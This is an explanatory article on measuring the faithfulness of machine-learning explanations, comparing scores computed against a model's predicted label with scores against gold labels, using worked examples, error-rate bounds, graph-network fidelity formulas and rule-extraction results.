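# Predicted or gold labels as the reference for measuring explanation faithfulness

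## What does a faithfulness test compare, and where does a label enter it?

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation of a machine-learning model's output reflects what the model relied on to produce it. Researchers measure it because nobody can read the reasons for an output directly off a large neural network, and because people act on explanations. In the United States, a lender that rejects a loan application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that if a model made the decision, the lender must give the reasons the model relied on.

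In many faithfulness tests, the evaluator changes the input in a way the explanation suggests, runs the model again, and compares the new output with a reference label. This label can be the model's answer on the full input or the correct answer recorded in the dataset, and the same explanation can get opposite scores depending on which is used.

### Classifiers, labels and explanations

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, a classifier might sort film reviews into positive, neutral and negative. For each review x, it outputs a probability p_c(x) for each class c, and the three probabilities sum to 1. The predicted label, ŷ, is the class with the highest probability. The dataset also gives each review a gold label, y, which usually comes from a human annotator and counts as the correct answer. The model makes an error when ŷ and y differ, and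 the error rate, ε, is the share of inputs on which this happens. The gold labels do not depend on the model, so they stay the same if a second classifier is trained on the same reviews, even though many of the predicted labels may change.

An attribution is an explanation that gives each input feature (a word, a pixel, a line on a loan application) an importance score. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of over 110 explanation methods, uses the review "This movie is great. I love it." as an example. An attribution for this review might give "great" and "love" high scores and the other words scores near zero. A rationale is a simpler explanation that selects the important features without scoring them. The usual way to turn an attribution into a rationale is to keep the k features with the highest scores.

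Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines as how convincing an explanation is to people. Lyu and colleagues give two extreme examples. A copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If a list of the words that readers themselves would go by were presented as the model's reasons, it would be perfectly plausible even though it had nothing to do with the model.

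### The keep test and the removal test

We cannot observe a model's true reasons directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Two popular proxies for attributions and rationales work by deleting text. They come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each gold label.

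The keep test shows the model only the explanation. The evaluator runs the classifier on the full input x and notes the predicted label ŷ and its probability. Then the evaluator deletes everything except the rationale r, runs the classifier on what remains, and reads off the probability of that same class. The difference is the sufficiency score:

sufficiency = p_ŷ(x) − p_ŷ(r)

A lower score is better. A score near zero means the model's confidence in its answer is about the same with the highlighted words alone as with the whole text.

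The removal test deletes the explanation and keeps the rest, x∖r. Its score is comprehensiveness:

comprehensiveness = p_ŷ(x) − p_ŷ(x∖r)

A higher comprehensiveness score is better, because removing the words the model relied on should lower its confidence. Both scores run from −1 to 1. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the model became more confident after the supposedly important words were removed. DeYoung and colleagues call that counter-intuitive if those words were the reason for the prediction, and *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) describes it as a sign that the attribution may not be faithful.

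*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the removal test as a check for false positives (highlighted features that do not matter) and the keep test as a check for false negatives (features that matter but are not highlighted). A long enough highlight can easily satisfy either test. If it covers the whole review, for example, sufficiency is exactly 0, so a fair comparison between methods needs highlights of equal length. DeYoung and colleagues set k for each dataset to the average length of the human rationales. They also report averages over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words, which makes the result depend less on any one cut-off.

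On film reviews, with a classifier that scored 0.97 on the task, they compared several ways of ranking words. LIME, which perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the outputs, got a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, while random rankings got 0.058 and 0.330. Attention weights, which the network uses to mix information from different words, were more plausible than LIME in that they matched the human highlights better (0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of overlap), but they seemed less faithful, with a comprehensiveness of 0.129.

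In both formulas, the evaluator picks ŷ once, from the full input, and tracks that class in every later run, even if another class then scores higher. This is still the convention in recent work. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) defines the ŷ in its sufficiency formula as the top class on the full input, and Shanklin and colleagues state explicitly that the class does not change when the model sees other inputs.

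Papers calculate these scores differently, so a reader has to check whether a higher score is better or worse. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, replace negative sufficiency differences with 0 and subtract the result from 1, so that higher is better. Subhash and colleagues use absolute values in both measures, which discards the sign. Other papers call the keep test fidelity− and the removal test fidelity+.

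A coarser version of the test ignores probabilities and uses only the predicted class. The input after deletion is called the reduced input, and ŷ′ is the model's prediction on it. Agreement is the share of inputs with ŷ′ = ŷ, and reduced-input accuracy is the share with ŷ′ = y. Carton and colleagues use reduced-input accuracy alongside their probability scores to compare a model's accuracy on full texts with its accuracy on rationales alone. A faithful explanation should produce high agreement in a keep test and low agreement in a removal test.

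### Three places where a label enters

The first place is the explained class, the class for which the explanation method has to find supporting features. Many attribution methods cannot start without one. A gradient method, for instance, measures how strongly the score of a chosen class responds to small changes in each feature, and a different class will generally give different highlights. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the model as f_c to make this dependence visible. They advise anyone who finds two methods in disagreement to check first that both were explaining the same output. The usual choice is ŷ, but an evaluator can supply y instead, and *Don't be fooled* (2023) examines methods under both choices. (Supplying y carries a risk of label leakage, in which the selection of features itself gives the label away.)

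The reference label comes in later, when the evaluator scores the reduced input. It is the subscript on p in the formulas above. DeYoung and colleagues call it j and define it as the predicted class, but the formulas can also be computed for any other class.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, cite the same two formulas and describe the scores as changes in probability "towards the ground truth label". In one experiment they trained two-class models on strings of punctuation with random labels, so the models had nothing to learn and performed at chance. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were between −0.07 and 0.01 for all six attribution methods. They interpret such scores as correctly reflecting that the models had no pattern in the data to exploit. But if they computed the scores as described, the averages would be near zero however much the models relied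 on the highlighted token. With two classes, any probability one class loses goes to the other, so the same shift counts as positive when the gold label is one class and negative when it is the other. Random labels make the two cases about equally common, so the shifts roughly cancel. Scores measured against the predicted label ŷ would not cancel in this way. The choice of label would hardly matter for the classifiers in the paper's other experiment, which detected causal statements with an F1 score above 0.98, because ŷ and the gold label y coincide on nearly every input.

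The explained class and the reference label are separate choices. An evaluator can ask a method for the words that support ŷ and then score the reduced input by the probability of y, or do the reverse. The code runs either way, and the result looks like any other comprehensiveness score. Some explanations have no explained class. Attention weights, for example, are the same for every class, but the evaluator must still pick a reference label to test them.

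The last place a label can enter is the training data of a helper model, which only some tests use. One reason to use a helper is that deleting words leaves odd text. Lyu and colleagues point out that a classifier may lose confidence in a mangled sentence simply because it has never seen anything like it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) addresses this with a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The experimenter deletes the top-ranked features from both the training and test data, trains a new model on the altered training data, and measures how far accuracy drops. ROAR uses gold labels both as the training target and as the reference. The drawback, according to Lyu and colleagues, is that the retrained model is no longer the model that needed explaining.

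Some faithfulness tests use a simulator, a person or second model that tries to predict the explained model's output with the help of an explanation. Simulators are useful for explanations in words, which may not identify any part of the input that could be deleted. The simulator's target is the explained model's decision, right or wrong, so a simulator model is trained on predicted labels. If it were trained on gold labels, it would learn to do the task, and its success would be weak evidence about the explained model. Human simulators have a related problem because, as Lyu and colleagues observe, people find it difficult to set aside their own view of what the gold label should be.

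Gold labels can also come in through a helper that people don't usually think of as a model. Subhash and colleagues describe a measure for explanations made of high-level concepts. It takes the best possible rule for guessing the gold label y from the concepts and divides the rule's accuracy above chance by the original model's. The rule is fitted to gold labels, and both accuracies use y as the reference. The result shows how much of the model's success the concepts could reproduce, but a rule might reach the same accuracy while making different mistakes.

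### One review, two scores

Suppose a film review praises the photography and music but complains about the plot. The annotator labeled the review neutral, but the classifier labels it positive. An attribution method applied to the "positive" prediction highlights the words of praise. The evaluator deletes those words and runs the classifier again.

| Class | Full review | Highlighted words removed | Full minus removed |
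|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (predicted label) | 0.60 | 0.25 | +0.35 |
| Neutral (gold label) | 0.30 | 0.65 | −0.35 |
| Negative | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The removal score against the predicted label is 0.60 − 0.25 = +0.35. The model classified the review as positive, and removing the highlighted words sharply lowers the probability it assigns to that label. The prediction therefore depended on those words, as the explanation claimed, and a faithful explanation should produce this result.

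Against the gold label, the score is 0.30 − 0.65 = −0.35. The highlighted words were lowering the probability of the correct answer, "neutral", which rose from 0.30 to 0.65 when they were removed. Someone trying to repair the classifier might care more about this than about the score against the predicted label, but it is not evidence against the explanation. The usual rule is that a negative comprehensiveness score means the highlights are probably unfaithful. That rule assumes the predicted label is the reference, so applying it here would lead to the wrong conclusion.

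Variants of the formula give different results for this example. If negative values are replaced by 0, the gold-label score becomes 0, as though the words had no effect on the model. If absolute values are used, both scores become 0.35 and the difference between the references disappears. An evaluator who forgot to hold the class fixed, and compared the top probabilities before and after deletion, would get 0.60 − 0.65 = −0.05 and might report that the deletion had made the model slightly more confident, without noticing that the confidence was in a different answer. In the label-only version, ŷ′ is "neutral", so the review counts against agreement and in favour of reduced-input accuracy.

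So far, the method has been explaining "positive". If the evaluator had asked it to explain "neutral", it might have highlighted the complaint about the plot, and the removal test would have to check whether the probability of "neutral" fell. The gold label would then be the matching reference, and the score against the predicted label would need careful interpretation instead.

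## When can the two references rank explanation methods differently?

In the film review example, which the classifier got wrong, the same explanation received opposite scores under the two references. But a faithfulness test usually averages scores over many inputs to compare explanation methods. The choice of reference label can change which of two methods scores higher, but only through the inputs the model gets wrong, so the error rate limits how much the two results can differ.

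Shanklin and colleagues formally define a reversed ranking. They call two measures of faithfulness rank-non-equivalent if, in some case, one ranks explanation e strictly above e′ and the other ranks e′ strictly above e. They use the definition to compare different tests, such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but it also applies when the test stays the same and the reference label changes. A single error is then enough to satisfy it. Suppose the model misclassifies an input, repeats the mistake when given only e, and predicts the correct label when given only e′. A keep test ranks e higher if the reference is the predicted label ŷ, and e′ higher if the reference is the gold label y.

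A reversal on one input doesn't determine how the averages compare, so we need to count cases. The five-case count below, the bounds that follow from it and the numerical examples are original derivations from the definitions, not results from the cited papers.

### Five things that can happen to an input

If a test uses only predicted classes, three labels matter for each input: the gold label y, the predicted label ŷ and the model's prediction on the reduced input, ŷ′. They can match or differ in five ways.

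| Case | Prediction on full input | Prediction on reduced input | Counts towards agreement | Counts towards reduced-input accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right | Yes | Yes |
| B | Right | Wrong | No | No |
| C | Wrong | The same wrong answer | Yes | No |
| D | Wrong | Right | No | Yes |
| E | Wrong | A different wrong answer | No | No |

Let each letter also stand for the share of inputs in that case. Then:

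agreement = A + C

reduced-input accuracy = A + D

agreement − reduced-input accuracy = C − D

The two scores are identical in cases A and B, which cover the inputs that the model gets right. On inputs that it gets wrong, agreement increases when the model repeats its mistake, while reduced-input accuracy increases when the model corrects it. Neither score increases when the model makes a new mistake.

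The model's predictions on the full inputs do not depend on the explanation method, so A + B is 1 − ε and C + D + E is ε for every method. Changing the method can only move inputs between A and B, or among C, D and E. Since C and D both lie between 0 and ε, agreement and reduced-input accuracy differ by at most ε.

A method whose highlights reproduce every prediction has an agreement of 1, but its reduced-input accuracy is 1 − ε because it reproduces the errors too. If the reduced-input accuracy in a keep test is higher than the model's accuracy on full inputs, the highlights must have changed some of the model's answers. That may be useful to someone who wants correct answers, but it is evidence against the method's faithfulness.

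The same five cases apply to a removal test, except that lower scores are now better. The film review belongs to case D, because deleting the praise changed the answer from wrong to right. That is a success for the explanation when measured by agreement, but a failure when measured by reduced-input accuracy.

### A reversal on 100 inputs

Suppose a classifier sorts 100 inputs into three classes and gets 80 right. An evaluator runs a keep test on two explanation methods, P and Q, with highlights of equal length, and counts the outcomes.

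| Method | A | B | C | D | E | Agreement (A + C) | Reduced-input accuracy (A + D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 72 | 8 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 90 | 72 |
| Q | 76 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 80 | 86 |

P leads by 10 inputs on agreement but trails by 14 on reduced-input accuracy. The evaluator used the same runs of the same model for both results and changed only the label it compared with ŷ′.

The disagreement comes entirely from the 20 inputs the model got wrong. Given only P's highlights, the model repeats its mistake on 18 of them and never gives the correct answer. Given only Q's, it repeats the mistake on 4 and gives the correct answer on 10. At least by this test, P's highlights are much more informative about what the model relied on when it went wrong. Q's highlights seem to pick out evidence for the correct answer, including some that was not enough to produce that answer when the model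 saw the whole input. The model's accuracy is also higher on Q's highlights (86) than on the full input (80), so Q's highlights must change some of its answers.

Discarding the inputs the model gets wrong makes the two references agree, but the evaluation then measures only how faithful the explanations are when the model is right. A method can do well on those inputs and still explain mistakes badly. Q wins by 76 to 72 on the remaining inputs, but P wins on agreement over all 100.

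### How big a lead is safe?

Papers often report only one of the two scores, either reduced-input accuracy or agreement. A reader can use the model's error rate to tell whether the missing score could have put a different method first.

Method P's lead over method Q in agreement, minus its lead in reduced-input accuracy, is

(C_P − D_P) − (C_Q − D_Q)

Each bracket lies between −ε and ε, so the two leads differ by at most 2ε. A method that leads by more than 2ε under one reference therefore also leads under the other, and one that leads by exactly 2ε at least ties. In the example, ε is 0.20, so the threshold is 40 percentage points, and P led by only 10.

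The threshold is a worst case, reached only if one method reproduces every error and the other corrects every error. The gap will usually be smaller with real methods, but lowering the threshold requires information beyond ε.

An evaluator who can separate correct predictions from errors can use a tighter rule. On correct predictions, both references give the same lead, A_P − A_Q. The ranking reverses only if the results on the errors outweigh this lead under one reference but not the other. The errors make up a share ε of the inputs, so they cannot overturn a lead of ε or more. On the correct predictions, P trails Q by only 4 of the 100 inputs, so the 20 errors could easily decide the ranking.

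In two-class tasks, the only alternative to a wrong prediction is the correct class. Case E therefore disappears, C + D = ε, and any error that a method fails to reproduce becomes a correction. Of two methods, the one with higher agreement on the errors has lower accuracy on them, by the same margin. The two references rank the methods in opposite orders whenever the methods differ by more on the errors than on the correct predictions (both measured as shares of all inputs).

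Error rates in published evaluations can be large enough for the two references to rank methods differently. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) evaluated explanations of graph neural networks, which classify items in a network using the links between them. The classifier was right on 92.6 per cent of items in a network of Facebook pages, so a lead of 14.8 points would be safe there. On Cora, a citation network, accuracy was 80.3 per cent and the threshold rises to 39.4 points. On a network of film actors, accuracy was only 28.6 per cent. The error rate of 71.4 per cent puts the threshold above 100 points, so no lead is safe. In the extreme case, a method that reproduced every prediction would have 100 per cent agreement and a reduced-input accuracy of 28.6 per cent, while a method that turned every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right would have zero agreement and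 a reduced-input accuracy of 71.4 per cent.

These calculations need the error rate on the inputs that the evaluator explains. Amara and colleagues selected 100 test items to explain per dataset, and the error rate on those items may differ from the rate on the full test set. The difference can be large if the evaluator selects inputs by class. In their data from the online marketplace eBay, 1.48 per cent of transactions were fraudulent, so a classifier that labelled every transaction legitimate would be right about 98.5 per cent of the time but would miss every fraud. For that dataset they explained only frauds that the model had detected, which makes ε zero. They reported results for only one of the two references because the other results would have been identical.

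A model's accuracy on full inputs and its accuracy on reduced inputs only loosely constrain how often its two sets of predictions agree. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) studies how many individual predictions change when a company replaces one model with an updated one. In its example, the old model is 90 per cent accurate and the new one is 91 per cent accurate, and the share of changed predictions can be anywhere from 1 to 19 per cent. The share is lowest when the new model keeps all the correct answers and fixes a few mistakes, and highest when the two models never make a mistake on the same input. The same arithmetic applies to one model's predictions on full and reduced inputs, so a keep test with those two accuracies is compatible with any agreement from 81 to 99 per cent.

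### Absolute values can make the gold label irrelevant

Some scores that use gold labels are not versions of reduced-input accuracy. Amara and colleagues offer users a choice between explaining the "phenomenon", meaning the true labels in the data, and explaining the "model", meaning its predictions. Their explanations are small sets of links, which they test by keeping only those links (fidelity−) or removing them (fidelity+). Write 1(…) for a function that equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. For either test, their scores are

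phenomenon fidelity = average of |1(ŷ = y) − 1(ŷ′ = y)|

model fidelity = 1 − average of 1(ŷ′ = ŷ)

Both scores measure change, so a good explanation has a low score when the evaluator keeps it and a high score when the evaluator removes it.

Model fidelity is the share of inputs on which the prediction changes, or 1 minus agreement, which is B + D + E in the notation of the five cases. Phenomenon fidelity is the share on which the model's answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The absolute value makes both changes count as 1, so this share is B + D. The two scores differ only by E, the share of inputs on which the model swaps one wrong answer for another.

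In a two-class task, E is zero, so the phenomenon formula gives the same score on every input whether the evaluator uses gold labels or the model's predictions.

PyTorch Geometric, a software library for graph neural networks, implements the same pair of formulas in *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity*. In a two-class task, switching from one formula to the other should not change the score if the explanation stays the same. In GraphFramEx, however, the choice between phenomenon and model also determines which label the explanation method tries to explain. Any difference in scores in a two-class task must then come from different explanations rather than from the formula.

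With three or more classes, the gold-label version can be lower but not higher, because E cannot be negative. A lower score makes an explanation look better in a keep test and worse in a removal test. GraphFramEx combines the two tests into a "characterization score", the harmonic mean of fidelity+ and 1 − fidelity−, which is high only if both parts are high. Using gold labels can lower the first part and raise the second, so the effect on the combined score depends on how many inputs fall into case E in each test.

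Phenomenon and model fidelity can rank two methods in opposite orders only because of case E. Suppose that, in another keep test with 80 correct predictions out of 100, method R changes 10 correct predictions to wrong ones and reproduces all 20 errors. Method T changes only 6 correct predictions to wrong ones, but it turns 10 of the errors into different errors and reproduces the rest. Phenomenon fidelity is then 10 for R and 6 for T, which favors T, while model fidelity is 10 for R and 16 for T, which favors R. Since E lies between 0 and ε for each method, a lead of ε or more under one measure cannot be reversed under the other. This is half the margin required in the comparison with reduced-input accuracy.

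### One formula, two readings

The absolute value is what protects phenomenon fidelity in two-class tasks. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, the survey whose definitions GraphFramEx extends, use the same expression without it:

fidelity = average of [1(ŷ = y) − 1(ŷ′ = y)]

If y is the gold label, the signed drop is the drop in accuracy from full to reduced inputs. Each correct answer that becomes wrong adds 1 to B, each wrong answer that becomes correct adds 1 to D, and the score is B − D. Full-input accuracy is the same for every explanation method, so the signed drop always ranks methods as reduced-input accuracy does. It can therefore rank them differently from agreement, even when there are only two classes.

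Yuan and colleagues describe the score as a change in accuracy, which suggests that the reference is the gold label. But below the formula they define y as "the original prediction". Taken literally, that makes the first term 1 on every input, and the formula becomes 1 minus agreement, or B + D + E. The two readings can rank methods differently, as the keep test on P and Q shows. Lower is better for the three change scores in this table.

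| Score | In terms of the cases | P | Q | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | A + C | 90 | 80 | P |
| Model fidelity− | B + D + E | 10 | 20 | P |
| Phenomenon fidelity− | B + D | 8 | 14 | P |
| Reduced-input accuracy | A + D | 72 | 86 | Q |
| Signed accuracy drop | B − D | 8 | −6 | Q |

Phenomenon fidelity uses the gold label but ranks the methods the same way agreement does. The 10 errors that Q's highlights correct count against Q under phenomenon fidelity and in its favour under the signed drop. Knowing that a paper "used gold labels" is therefore not enough to predict its ranking. The reader also needs to know whether the formula takes absolute values and, if so, whether it takes them for each input or only after averaging. An absolute value taken after averaging would turn Q's −6 into 6, but cases B and D would already have cancelled.

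### Wrong answers change more easily than right ones

If models almost never moved from a wrong answer to the right one, D would be tiny and choosing between B + D and B − D would make little practical difference. Research on model compression offers evidence on how often models make this move. Compression reduces the computing resources a language model needs, for instance by storing its weights with fewer digits. Researchers then compare the compressed model's answers with the original model's and with the gold labels, so each question falls into one of the same five cases, except that the second prediction comes from a changed model instead of a changed input.

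Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, tested six compression schemes on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original, but under the harsher schemes up to 13.6 per cent of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. B − D was therefore close to zero, while B + D was not. They call B + D "flips" and exclude changes from one wrong answer to another (E), partly because users may care less about them. E was smaller than B + D but too large to ignore, since including it would have raised the number of flips by 19 per cent on the HellaSwag benchmark and by 43 per cent on MMLU.

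B and D nearly cancel, even though a right answer that changes always becomes wrong and a wrong one that changes may stay wrong. MMLU questions have four options, so a wrong answer that changes has only about a one-in-three chance of becoming right if the model picks another option at random. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by showing that wrong answers are much less stable. When they compressed Llama2-70b, a large open model, to 4 bits per weight, 5.0 per cent of its correct MMLU answers changed, against 13.2 per cent of its incorrect ones. Before compression, the average gap in probability between the model's top two options was 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so a smaller disturbance was enough to change a wrong answer.

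This evidence applies only partly to faithfulness tests. Deleting most of a text is a much bigger disturbance than rounding weights, and an explanation method chooses the deletions deliberately. But the small gap between the top two options on errors is already present in the original model on the full input, so it also affects tests that reduce the input. A removal test might even push more errors into case D than compression does. A good explanation of a wrong prediction identifies the evidence for the wrong class, and if the correct class was the runner-up, deleting that evidence will tend to make the correct class the new prediction.

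Later work on changed models also separates these quantities. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) pre-registered the hypothesis that the net change in accuracy can be near zero because harmful and beneficial flips cancel, while the gross number of changed answers stays large. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Here, Move Less Elsewhere*, trained language models to write code and then checked how their answers in mathematics changed. They count "harmful flips", "incidental corrections" and changes between two incorrect answers separately, which correspond to B, D and E. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models and warns that fidelity to the original model and accuracy on the task diverge. None of these papers tests explanations, but reporting only reduced-input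 accuracy when evaluating explanations loses the same information as reporting only the change in accuracy when compressing a model.

### Probability scores change sign on errors

The scores so far don't account for the model's confidence. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use probabilities, and in a two-class task the definitions again imply an exact relationship between the predicted-label and gold-label versions of each score.

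Let s be the predicted-label score for one input, which is the probability of ŷ on the full input minus its probability on the reduced input. If the model was right, y and ŷ are the same class, so the gold-label score is also s. If the model was wrong and there are only two classes, any probability ŷ loses goes to y, so the gold-label score is −s.

Now let S_correct be the average of s over the inputs the model got right, and S_wrong its average over the errors. The averages over the whole dataset are

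predicted-label average = (1 − ε)·S_correct + ε·S_wrong

gold-label average = (1 − ε)·S_correct − ε·S_wrong

The gold-label version subtracts the part of the score that comes from the model's errors. In a removal test, where a high score is supposed to be good, a method therefore loses points for finding the features that caused the model's mistakes. It loses more when removing those features causes a larger fall in the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

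Suppose the error rate is 20 per cent and an evaluator runs a removal test on two methods, U and V.

| | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on correct predictions (S_correct) | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Average score on errors (S_wrong) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Predicted-label average | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Gold-label average | 0.14 | 0.26 |

V explains correct predictions slightly better than U does, but explains errors much worse. It therefore scores below U on the predicted-label average and above U on the gold-label average. V's gold-label average would be even higher if its highlights on errors were so bad that deleting them made the model more confident in its mistakes.

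If the error rate is 50 per cent and the method does equally well on correct and incorrect predictions, the gold-label average is zero, whatever the value of s. This is the cancellation described earlier for the models Kamp and colleagues trained on random labels.

If a paper on a two-class task reports both averages and the model's accuracy, readers can calculate how well each method explains the model's errors. Half the sum of the two averages is the contribution of the correct predictions, and half their difference is the contribution of the errors. Dividing the errors' contribution by the error rate gives the average score on errors. For U, this is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50.

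With three or more classes, the sign change is not always exact, because the probability that leaves ŷ can go to a class that is neither ŷ nor y. In the film review, "positive" lost 0.35 and "neutral" gained all of it, so the two scores were exact opposites. If "negative" had gained the 0.35 instead, the gold-label score would have been zero, even though "positive" would have lost just as much.

The 2ε bound still holds for any number of classes. When an evaluator compares two methods, the probabilities on the full input are the same for both and cancel. On each misclassified input, the effect of switching labels then depends only on the gap between the probabilities of ŷ and y on each method's reduced input. That gap lies between −1 and 1 for each method, so switching labels can change one method's lead over the other by at most 2 on each misclassified input and by at most 2ε on average.

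Absolute values have the same effect on probabilities as on predicted classes. In a two-class task, |s| and |−s| are equal, so taking the absolute value on each input makes the two references give identical scores. *GInX-Eval* (2023) sets out fidelity formulas of this kind, with gold labels and absolute values in both the class and the probability versions. GraphFramEx's probability formulas are less consistent. The phenomenon version is signed and the model version takes absolute values, so an evaluator who switches between them changes two things at once. In a two-class task, removing the absolute values from one or adding them to the other would be enough to decide whether the label matters at all. (Amara and colleagues report their own results with the class-based formulas, where this problem does not arise.)

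Signed averages can also be hard to interpret if the reference is unclear. In a keep test by Yuan and colleagues, the explanation method SubgraphX had an average probability drop of −0.1085 on a dataset of tweets, so the probability of the reference class rose on average when the model was given only the explanation. If the reference was the predicted label, the explanations made the model more confident in its original answers on average. If it was the gold label, some of the rise may have come from tweets that the model had misclassified and the explanations moved it towards the correct answer, which would be evidence of lower agreement.

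An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by recording results for both labels on every input. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this while measuring how an image classifier responds when parts of its internal representation are switched off. It records the probability of the true class, the probability of the class the model originally ranked first, and whether the top class changed. It also records a margin, the true class's raw score minus the highest score of any other class, which is positive exactly when the classifier is right. We can place each image in one of the five cases using the sign of the margin before and after the parts are switched off and whether the top class changed.

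## Why score an explanation against the model's own prediction?

An evaluator who records results for both labels still has to decide which result measures faithfulness. The main argument for the predicted label is that faithfulness is defined as a relation between an explanation and a model, and the correct answer is part of neither. Shanklin and colleagues define it this way, so they track the score of the class the model predicts.

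Suppose someone changes the film review's gold label from "neutral" to "positive". The classifier and the highlighted words stay the same, but the removal score against the gold label rises from −0.35 to +0.35. The score against the predicted label stays at +0.35. A measure of how well the highlights reflect the classifier's reasons should not change unless the highlights or the classifier change.

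Jacovi and Goldberg propose a guideline that tests of faithfulness should not involve human-provided gold labels. They argue that we should be able to interpret a model's wrong predictions in the same way as its right ones. They add that gold labels bring in people's expectations about what the model should do, which pushes the evaluation towards plausibility.

They make a related point about judging explanations by how well people perform with them. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find the explanations more convincing when the model was right and so make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasons.

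The guideline comes from an opinion piece that supports it with argument rather than experiment. The worry about human expectations does not apply to datasets in which a computer program generates the inputs and labels them by a fixed rule. The argument from the definition still applies to these datasets, because the labels come from the rule, not the model. A blanket ban on gold labels also goes slightly too far, because phenomenon fidelity uses them but gives the same score as model fidelity in a two-class task.

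### Fidelity and accuracy in rule extraction

Researchers separated these two references in the 1990s, when they tried to make neural networks understandable by extracting rules from them. They wanted a short list of if-then rules, or a decision tree (a series of questions about the input's features), that gave the same answers as the network. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, treated this as a learning problem in which the learner can query the network as well as study examples. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, defined the task as producing a comprehensible description that closely approximates the network's predictive behavior. This definition does not require the description to be correct about the data.

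The algorithm TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced, begins by replacing the gold labels. It runs the network on every training example and uses the network's answer as the label. It then grows a decision tree one question at a time, starting each time from the point n with the highest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

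Here reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at point n in the tree, and fidelity(n) is the estimated share of those inputs on which the tree and the network agree. TREPAN therefore adds the next question where it could increase agreement the most. If too few training examples reach a point, TREPAN generates artificial inputs and labels them with the network, so that it has at least 1,000 examples before it chooses a question.

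Craven and Shavlik scored the finished trees on unseen examples for accuracy, the share of examples the tree classified correctly, and fidelity, the share on which the tree agreed with the network. Fidelity is the same measure as agreement, with the tree's answer in place of ŷ′. All four of their tasks had two classes, so the five-case count from the previous section also gives the share of the network's errors that each tree repeated. They did not report the last column below, which is calculated from their figures. All values are percentages.

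| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Network errors repeated by the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing heart disease | 84.5 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 90 |
| Predicting a politician's party from votes | 92.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 83 |
| Finding protein-coding regions in DNA | 94.1 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 58 |
| Recognizing promoters (DNA sites where the copying of a gene starts) | 90.6 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 40 |

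Similar accuracy doesn't make a tree a good stand-in for its network. All four trees are within 3 points of their networks' accuracy, but the heart disease tree repeats about nine in ten of its network's mistakes, and the promoter tree only four in ten. If someone used the promoter tree to find out why the network had misclassified a piece of DNA, the tree would usually have classified that piece correctly.

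In his thesis, Craven reran TREPAN on the promoter task with larger trees and more queries. Fidelity rose from 85.7 to 89.1 per cent, and the share of repeated errors, calculated the same way, rose to about 59 per cent. Accuracy fell from 87.6 to 87.4 per cent, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed the improvement.

Craven also applied TREPAN to a network that forecast the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The network predicted the direction of the next day's change correctly 61.6 per cent of the time and the tree 60.6 per cent, but they agreed on only about 80 per cent of days. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, note that researchers mainly judge the fidelity of a stand-in model by how far its prediction performance differs from the original's. If performance means accuracy,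 that approach would find a gap of one point here and miss the disagreement on about a fifth of days. However, comparing predicted classes can exaggerate the difference between two models. Trading on the tree's forecasts would have produced profits and losses much like the network's. Craven attributes this to the many network forecasts that were close to zero, where a tiny difference changes the predicted direction.

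Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, showed that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. Write f_N(x) for the network's answer, f_R(x) for the answer the rules give, and h(x) for the correct answer. Then:

fidelity = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ h(x)]

On a test input that the network gets wrong, rules extracted from it lose accuracy if they give the network's answer and lose fidelity if they give the correct one. Several researchers have extracted rules that were more accurate than the original network. Raising the fidelity of such rules to 100 per cent would lower their accuracy to the network's.

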